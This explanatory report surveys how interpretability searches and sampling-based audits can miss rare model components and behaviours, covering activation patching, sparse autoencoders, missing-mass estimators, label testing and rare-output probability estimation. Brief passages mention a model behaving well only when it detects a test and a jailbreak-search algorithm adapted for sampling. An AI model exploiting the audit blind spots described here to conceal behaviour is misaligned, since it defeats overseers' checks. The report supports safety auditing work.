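# Coverage guarantees in interpretability searches and the risk of missing rare components

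## What does it mean for a search inside a model to cover it?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as naming the right city for a landmark, and searches the network for the parts that produce it. Safety researchers also want these searches to find parts nobody was looking for, such as those behind a dangerous capability that a model does not show in ordinary use. Large networks have too many parts to test one by one, so researchers sample inputs, group similar parts, estimate effects instead of measuring them, or work from a list of limited length. Any of these shortcuts can miss something. Coverage is the share of important parts that a search finds. A coverage guarantee gives an upper limit, under stated assumptions, on how many parts the search missed or how much the missed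 parts matter.

### The parts of a model

A language model reads text in small units called tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a paper presenting a browser tool for non-experts, that the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which a stack of layers then refines step by step. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, in a sentence where Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice hands over a snack, a head at the last word can read from the position of "Bob". Each layer also contains neurons, units that each output a single number. In image models, some neurons respond to something as simple as a curve.

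A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. The standard illustration uses word vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that one direction stands for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this picture throughout *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, but admit that it is hard to define a feature satisfactorily. They offer three working definitions and warn against settling on one too early.

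Features often seem not to have their own neurons, which makes them harder to find. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in a tiny network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but fitted in extra ones at overlapping angles when they were rarely active. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm.

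Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a long learned list called the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an activation x yields coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the dictionary directions weighted by c. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. One resulting latent was active only on apostrophes. The researchers choose the dictionary's length in advance, as a multiple of the activation's length. Activations in the small model Pythia-70M have 512 numbers, so a multiple of two gives 1,024 latents,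 however many features the model really has.

In this report, a component is any part that a search can return, whether a neuron, an attention head or a feature. Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component matters. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves one activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of the original. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to change the city. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

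Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a study from Google DeepMind, turn this into a number. They start from a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and overwrite one component with its value from a reference prompt. The contribution of component n is

c(n) = | average of [ L(clean run with n overwritten) − L(clean run) ] |

where L scores the behaviour, for example by the probability of the correct next token, and the average runs over many pairs of prompts. The average matters for rare behaviour. A component that changes the score by 10 on one prompt pair in a million, and does nothing on the others, has a contribution of 0.00001.

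A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections said to produce a behaviour. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple example from vision, in which detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels feed a detector for cars. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates exploratory patching, which looks for circuits and usually tests components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, which changes many components at once to check that a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers switch off or replace the rest of the model.

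### Recall, precision and the component nobody tested

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 components and 5 of them matter for some behaviour. A search returns 100 components, including 4 of those 5. Recall is the share of the components that matter that were returned, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of the returned components that matter, which is 4 out of 100, or 4%. The fifth component that matters is a false negative, or miss. The other 96 returned components are false positives, or false alarms.

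The low precision is the easy failure to repair, although it looks like the bigger one. A researcher patches each of the 100 candidates, sees no effect from 96 of them and removes those from the list. This raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 80% because the missing component is among the 999,900 that nobody tested, and nothing in the list reveals it. Testing another 1,000 components at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

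The researcher also can't tell from the list how many important components the search missed. If 400 components mattered instead of 5, the list could look exactly the same, with 100 candidates and 4 confirmations, but recall would be 1%. Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The search in the example classifies 999,903 of the million components correctly, while a search that returned nothing would classify 999,995 correctly.

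The example treats each component as either mattering or not, but contributions vary in size, so someone has to choose a cutoff. If the missed component was the weakest of the five, a slightly higher cutoff raises recall from 80% to 100% with no change to the search. A recall figure therefore means little without its cutoff. Some guarantees limit the size of the missed effects rather than their number.

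### Why not test everything?

An exhaustive sweep would test every component, at least on the prompts in the sweep, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.6 million neurons. Researchers can patch each neuron separately at each token, so Kramár and colleagues count about 2.7 billion neuron positions for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each neuron position needs its own run of the model, so the sweep would take about ten months at a hundred runs a second.

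That sweep gives the answer for only one pair of prompts. The contribution defined above is an average over many pairs, and a hundred pairs would require a hundred sweeps. Testing components two at a time, to catch effects that appear only in combination, would take more than three billion billion runs for a single pair of prompts. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by treating a whole layer as one component, but then the search can identify only a layer.

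Attribution patching is the usual way to avoid the sweep. It uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, to estimate every component's effect at once, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues then patch the candidates themselves, starting from the top of the ranking. This second step removes false alarms, but it can miss a component that the gradient estimate wrongly places near the bottom, because that component never gets patched.

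### Components, inputs and meanings

A search can fall short in the components it lists, the inputs it tests them on, or its account of what a component does.

The first gap, seen in the worked example, arises because a search can return only what is on its list of candidates. A sweep over attention heads will not return neurons, and patching every latent in a sparse autoencoder will not find a feature that has no latent.

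A search can cover every component and still miss important inputs. For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, its makers took all 442,368 neurons of the language model Qwen3-8B, pushed each one up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The survey used only that prompt, and its makers warn that a neuron may act differently on others. The prompts that matter for a safety audit may be very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens. A sample of a hundred thousand tokens would probably contain no mention of them.

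A search can also find a component but describe it wrongly or only in part. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Sparse autoencoder latents can be misdescribed too. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latent does not activate on some apostrophes, and other latents respond to those in "we'll" or "don't", so anyone using the first as a general apostrophe detector would miss cases. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. A latent that looks clear on its strongest examples can drop out when the text is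 paraphrased. These failures are concentrated in rare features and can be predicted from how close a latent is to the cutoff.

Gaps in meaning are often gaps in inputs too, since a neuron's second role shows up only on text that triggers it. Auditors should still treat the two separately, because they will record a mislabeled component as checked, while an undiscovered one remains an open question.

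### The missing total

Recall is the fraction of the important components that a search finds, so measuring it requires knowing how many there are. In a small enough experiment, researchers can find that number by testing every component. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's ranking of attention components with the components' true effects in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, on a sample pair of prompts. This showed which important components attribution patching had ranked too low. On the largest models, the same comparison would require testing every component, which attribution patching is meant to avoid.

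Coverage is even harder to establish for features, because nobody has a full list of them to count against. Elhage and colleagues note that real models have no ground truth for what the features are. They avoided this problem in their toy networks only because they supplied the features themselves.

Researchers have recently reopened the question of whether features are the right unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one role that far outweighs the others. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most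 about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes furthest, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

If this view is right, one part of the coverage problem becomes much easier, because the architecture fixes the number of neurons and anyone can list them. The list would still not show which neurons matter for a given behaviour. Rare roles would also remain a problem. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" role. Their descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire, but the comparison is random text, which is an easier test than telling apart closely related passages.

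Patching is also limited because it requires a prompt on which the behaviour occurs and a score that measures it. An auditor who suspects a hidden capability but has never seen it has neither the prompt nor the score.

### Enumerative safety

One proposed answer is to start from the model's components instead of its behaviour, by listing every feature and checking that none is dangerous. This hope is called enumerative safety. It comes from the section "The Strategic Picture of Superposition" in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues say they want to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. They see the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" as a promising tool for this because it would let researchers make statements about all of a network's basic units, including those behind problems nobody had thought to look for. They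 observe that listing the features could be as simple as listing the neurons in a network without superposition, but that with superposition researchers must first find the directions that represent them.

A model that represents the world will also represent deception, so the presence of a deception feature would prove little. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a narrower claim might be useful, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits.

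Olah (2023) returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note also published by Anthropic. Olah writes that machine learning is normally concerned with average performance over a known range of inputs, whereas a claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. A complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over" and so a way to reach all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. By September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues were using the name "enumerative safety" and crediting the idea to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

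*Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook section, notes that critics dispute whether danger lies in individual features at all. Even if it does, the plan requires a far more complete search than ordinary research does. A study of how a model names cities can succeed if it finds most of the relevant components, but showing that no feature is dangerous requires examining every feature, and Olah's note mentions millions or billions of them. A dictionary that held 99.9% of ten million features would leave ten thousand unexamined.

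## What can a sample of inputs say about what it did not show?

Researchers who cannot examine every feature usually run the model on a large set of inputs and record what happens. If something never happens in the sample, elementary probability gives an upper bound on how common it can be. This bound is looser than it may sound and depends heavily on where the inputs came from.

### The rule of three

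Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs. One random input fails to show it with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, all n of them fail to show it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, a test of one million inputs has a 63% chance of catching it, and a test of three million has a 95% chance.

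An auditor usually faces the reverse problem, with n inputs, no sightings and an unknown p, and needs to know how large p could be before a clean test would be unlikely, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It has long been used in medicine, where a drug trial may record no cases of a side effect. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, cite a 1983 paper in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that zero events do not imply zero risk.

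If a behaviour does not appear in three million sampled inputs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is one in a million. At that rate it would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion inputs without the behaviour, so researchers have also tried to estimate how often rare behaviours occur without first observing them.

The limit has to be looser when an auditor watches for many kinds of things at once, because some will be missed by chance. Colombi and colleagues start from the limit log(M/α)/n, where M is the number of kinds, α is the accepted chance of error, and n is the number of inputs. With a million kinds, three million inputs and α at 5%, every kind that failed to appear has a rate below about 5.6 in a million. Watching a million kinds instead of one therefore loosens the limit only modestly, but the auditor has to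 know M. If the number of kinds is unbounded, they prove that no useful limit follows from the sample size alone, although they derive one that also uses the observed counts.

### Where the inputs come from

These limits apply only to the distribution the test inputs came from. Suppose a behaviour appears only when a user pastes in a contract written in Thai. If the test set contains no Thai contracts, three million inputs that don't show the behaviour put no limit on its rate in real use. If the test set contains them at a hundredth of their rate in real use, the limit is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

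Some mismatch is hard to avoid because users do things that testers never thought of, some look for harmful behaviour on purpose, and the mix of uses changes after the test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the recent work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A standard text corpus is a poor place to look for such problems. An auditor can include suspected triggers more often than they would occur in real use and then reweight the results, but this works only for triggers that somebody suspected.

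The inputs must also be independent, but tokens from the same document are not, because they share a language, a topic and an author. Three million tokens might come from only 3,000 documents. The limit for a behaviour that depends on a document's topic would then be one document in 1,000. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) makes the same point about collecting butterflies. Butterflies of one species cluster together, so days of collecting are more plausibly independent than individual specimens.

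The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If a detector catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

The rule of three works best for a behaviour that the auditor can name. Enumerative safety also concerns features that nobody has named, and for those the auditor can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation shows a kind not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of observations. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

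Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model is asked fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answers Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer is new is 3/15, or 0.20. The true value is 0.21, which is known because the example assigns a probability to every answer. But with counts this small, a single answer can change the estimate substantially. If the one "Qatar" had been another "Saudi Arabia", the estimate would have dropped to 0.13.

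The kinds already seen in a sample carry information about the kinds not seen. If one observation is removed, it would have been new to someone who had only the others exactly when its kind appears nowhere else in the sample. Repeating this for every observation gives the share that would have been new, which is the number of kinds that appeared once, divided by n.

A token in a language model can activate many latents at once, so it does not belong to one kind in the way a butterfly belongs to one species. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapt the estimate to this situation. The missing mass becomes the expected number of new features in the next input, which can be greater than 1. If feature j appears in a fraction p_j of inputs, the chance that it stays hidden for n inputs and then appears in the next one is

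p_j (1 − p_j)^n

A feature is n + 1 times as likely to appear exactly once in n + 1 inputs as it is to appear only in the last of them, because the single appearance is equally likely to come at any of the n + 1 places. Summed over all features, the expected number of new features in the next input after n is therefore the expected number that appear exactly once in n + 1 inputs, divided by n + 1. For a large sample, the number of features that appeared exactly once in the n inputs, divided by n, is a close enough estimate.

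Suppose a researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens through a model and its dictionary and finds 2,000 latents that activated exactly once. The estimate is 0.002 new features per further token, or one every 500 tokens. That rate falls as the search goes on, because each discovery leaves one fewer feature to find. A formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 allows for this. For a further sample t times the size of the original, it predicts

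t × (number seen once) − t² × (number seen twice) + t³ × (number seen three times) − …

new features. If 900 latents had activated exactly twice, another 100,000 tokens should reveal about 200 − 9 = 191 new ones. Eriksson finds that the formula is close to the best possible for further samples up to the size of the original. Well beyond that its errors become too large for it to be of use.

Clustering also causes problems for this estimate. A latent for Tagalog text might activate on hundreds of tokens in the sample's only Tagalog document, so it would not count as seen once even though it appeared in only one document. Counting by document is safer than counting by token. If the million tokens came from 1,000 documents, and 5,000 latents each appeared in only one document, the next document should contain about five new latents. That is 0.005 per token, two and a half times the first estimate.

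The derivation does not require features to appear independently, but Ayed and colleagues' error margins do. Eriksson gives an extreme case in which every animal lives in a single cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none, and any estimate made before finding the cave is useless. A sample with no Tagalog may leave us in a similar position for hundreds of latents. Eriksson avoids the independence assumption by capping how many kinds one observation can show, and an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents per token has such a cap. We must also assume something about how common the different kinds are. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator gets the missing mass right, in proportion to its size, for every distribution.

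No interpretability study appears to have applied these estimators to a model's features, although the calculation needs only a count of how often each latent activates. The nearest use is in a 2025 paper by Noorani and colleagues, cited by Colombi and colleagues, on how many times to repeat a query to observe every answer a language model can give.

### What a small missing mass leaves open

The estimate counts latents, so it leaves out any feature that has no latent. If all 16,000 latents in a dictionary had activated at least twice, the estimate would be zero, however many other features the model had. It measures how thoroughly the text has covered the dictionary's latents, not whether the dictionary is large enough to include a rare concept. The estimate would also be near zero for neurons, because almost all of them activate somewhere in a large sample, but it would give no information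 about their rare roles.

Missing mass also weights every feature by its frequency. A latent for nerve agent synthesis that activates once in a hundred million tokens adds only 0.00000001 to the total. An auditor could halve the missing mass by finding latents for uncommon surnames and be no closer to finding the latent for nerve agent synthesis.

The same total missing mass can come from one fairly common unseen feature or from thousands of very rare ones. The limit for many kinds narrows the possibilities. For a million latents and a million independent tokens, it implies that no unseen latent activates more than about once in 59,000 tokens, so a missing mass of 0.002 must be spread over at least about 120 latents. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026), Colombi, Beraha and colleagues obtain tighter limits by assuming a general shape for the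 distribution. They apply them to records of a police investigation into the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia organisation, around Milan, to judge whether the police could have missed a well-populated branch. The size of a branch is a reasonable guide to its importance for the police, but how often a feature activates is a much worse guide to how dangerous it is.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Sampling is also used to describe what a component does after a search has found it. Usually a language model writes a label after reading a few texts on which the component is most active. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses GPT-4o to label the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. GPT-4o reads the ten tokens with the highest activation and fifteen tokens with zero activation, each with five tokens of context on either side. It must describe the main pattern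 in under 20 words and may not list possible explanations.

The classic warning about this practice is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. The sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events. Those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used just one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

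Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four collections of text. Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a partly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A shared pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a component represents one thing.

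Shone and Dunlap write that researchers moved away from neurons partly because explanations of them change with the dataset. But Bolukbasi and colleagues' result does not directly contradict the recent work in favour of neurons. The "neurons" they studied were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, whereas Tigges and colleagues study the units inside a model's layers.

### Why a second role disappears

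Suppose a neuron activates on 10,000 tokens in a corpus, 9,900 of them about chess and 100 about poisons, and the poison activations are weaker. The ten top examples are all about chess, and so is the label. The label fits 99% of the tokens, but an auditor who searches the labels for "poison" will not find this neuron. Even if the labeller saw one poison example, it would probably leave poisons out of the label if it was told to give only the main pattern.

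Some researchers add weaker examples to the top ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. If 1% of the examples are poison, twenty random draws would include one only about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 300 draws.

The examples that activate a latent most strongly can also show an unusual role and hide its ordinary one. Anthropic's researchers named a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, by eye from a graph, that the name fits less than 10% of the latent's activations. A commenter fairly replied that weak activations affect the model's output less than strong ones. That helps less when a latent is used as an alarm, because a low threshold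 causes false alarms and a high one misses real cases.

Negative activations are easy to miss too. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron adds the name when its activation is negative. A list of its highest activations would leave those cases out.

### Testing a label on all the cases

A label is a prediction about when a component will activate, so researchers can test whether the component activates on inputs that fit the label and whether the inputs that activate it fit the label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran both tests on labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the 0.6% that GPT-4's own scoring rated highest. The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not activate on "Thursday". The labels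 covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons.

The high scores had come from ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues show that this scoring can easily miss errors in a label. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring reveals the error only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction q of texts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − q)^5, or about 5q for small q. If q is one in 10,000, the scoring would miss the error 99.95% of the time.

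Latents from sparse autoencoders have similar problems. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write ten new texts resembling each latent's examples, without using a label. Of 1,347 latents that had scored well for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% of real examples that got the same rating, so the failures were not due to poor texts.

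So only about 6% of these latents had a serious gap. But Tian and colleagues could test only latents with at least fifteen examples in two million tokens, and they dropped any that stopped activating on shortened examples. These two filters removed 79% of the latents in dictionaries of a million, so the rare latents, which matter most for a safety audit, went untested.

Published labels can also be plainly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, labelled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The example was chosen to demonstrate a better labelling method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

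Giving each component several labels is an obvious improvement. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups and labels each group. Earlier work had marked one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might have a single role, but the neuron responded to quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an", among other things. The PRISM method still misses any role that produces only weaker activations, because those fall outside the top 1%.

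Even the scores that researchers use to judge labels depend on the sample. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the model, dictionary and corpus fixed and redrew the examples at random. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores barely moved, so researchers can report a steady average even when the score of any single latent depends largely on which examples were drawn.

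inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A main job leaves room for a rare one. To have a 95% chance of seeing a role that accounts for one activation in 10,000, a labeller would need about 30,000 random examples from that neuron. For all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, that comes to about 13 billion examples.

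## Can a behaviour too rare to sample still be given a probability?

By the rule of three, three million clean inputs put a behaviour's rate below about one in a million. The true rate might be one in two million or one in a trillion, and the sample would probably look the same. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of telling such rates apart low probability estimation. It starts from a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a test C, which returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate, at limited cost,

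P( C(M(x)) = 1 ) for an input x drawn from D

when this probability is far smaller than one divided by the number of inputs a researcher can afford to run.

Such rates matter partly because a deployed model handles many more inputs than its testers do, and partly because a rare behaviour can become common when the inputs change. Wu and Hilton also consider a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. They suggest choosing D broad enough to give every input possible in deployment at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. Such a broad distribution would include inputs nobody had thought of, but each would be extremely rare, so ordinary sampling would not work.

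### Importance sampling

One approach is to sample from a different distribution q, in which the behaviour is more common, and then correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under D, and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, then

P(behaviour) = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) × C(M(x)) ]

Suppose one prompt in a million under the original distribution D mentions a certain chemical, and a model misbehaves on 20% of those prompts and on no others. The true rate of misbehaviour is one in five million. A researcher builds a new distribution q, in which half of the prompts mention the chemical, and draws 1,000 prompts from it. About 500 mention the chemical and about 100 lead to misbehaviour. Each of those 100 prompts was 500,000 times as likely under q as under D, so each gets a weight of 0.000002. The estimate is 100 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in five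 million, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would take five million prompts, on average, to produce one case.

The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every triggering input, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model also misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000 for an unrelated reason the researcher doesn't know about. The 1,000 prompts have only about a 0.5% chance of including such a case. The researcher would almost certainly still report one in five million, about a fiftieth of the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

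If samples from q contain no cases of the behaviour, the upper limit on its original rate is no tighter than with ordinary sampling. When p(x)/q(x) never exceeds some number W, n such samples give a 95% upper limit of about 3W/n. W is at least 1 because p and q each sum to 1, so this limit is never lower than the 3/n that the rule of three gives for ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton built two versions for language models. They study the event that a chosen target token gets the highest logit, the score a model gives each possible next token. The first version changes the probability of each input token separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws new inputs and repeats. It can fail when tokens matter in combination, for example if the target's logit is high only when the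 last two input tokens match.

The second version is a guided random walk through whole inputs. Each step proposes replacing one token, using gradients to favour replacements that should raise the target's logit. The standard Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule keeps the walk visiting inputs in the right proportions, so the weights can still be calculated. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

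Both versions have to find inputs that produce the behaviour, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, using a standard cryptographic function that scrambles data. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

### Activation extrapolation

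Researchers can use activation extrapolation to try something similar for language models. They run ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to the resulting activations and calculate how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the behaviour. This gives an estimate even if none of the inputs produced the behaviour.

Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the last activation before the model computes the logits. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then finds the shortest step from the average activation to one that would produce the target token. It splits every activation into a part along that direction and a remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated across the sample, and the method treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the remainder from any other. This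 turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target.

As a simplified example, suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high on about one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about seven have a high first part, about seven others have a high second part, and probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 7 × 7 = 49 successes among 4.3 billion combinations, or roughly one in 90 million.

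This is accurate only if the parts are independent, and a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee that. If a high first part made a high second part ten times as likely, the true rate would be about one in 10 million, and 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no example to reveal the mistake. Recombination also saves samples only if both parts contribute. In an idealised case where they contribute equally, estimating the probability p of a behaviour takes about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, which is about 32,000 instead of a billion when p is one in a billion.

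### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and random Spanish tokens. For each model and distribution, they ran 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, or all that were available in two cases with fewer. Each method could use about 2^16 (65,536) model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most targets even once.

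They scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the two numbers, so the rarest targets count as much as the others. It punishes underestimates more. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

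| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, guided random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best, and its random-walk version overtook the simpler one as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the best result on the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is far from precise. A method would have the same loss if its estimates were all 3.8 times too low or all 11 times too high. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

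The scoring also hid a weakness of importance sampling, which often gave an estimate of exactly zero. The loss is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted it using the true probabilities of the other targets, which an auditor wouldn't have.

### A second look at the same test

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without this adjustment. It scored the raw estimates with a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. One setting penalizes the two about equally, and another closely matches the Itakura–Saito loss.

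They also introduced a splitting method, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and measures how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit for each one. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and randomly perturbs each copy without letting it fall below the cutoff. This repeats until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round, so a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds at 40%.

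The ranking changed completely. With roughly equal penalties, the average losses on the four-layer model were 28 for splitting, 47 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, 380 for the random walk and 707 for the independent-token method. Importance sampling fell to last place because so many of its estimates for the rarest targets were zero. This comparison is more relevant to an auditor, who doesn't have the true probabilities needed to correct a zero estimate.

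Parulekar and Liu also found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. This helps it when underestimates are penalised more heavily than overestimates, and under that penalty its loss on the four-layer model was 857, compared with 4,547 for splitting. An auditor worried about catastrophe might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but that tendency on this benchmark doesn't guarantee that any given estimate is at least as high as the true probability.

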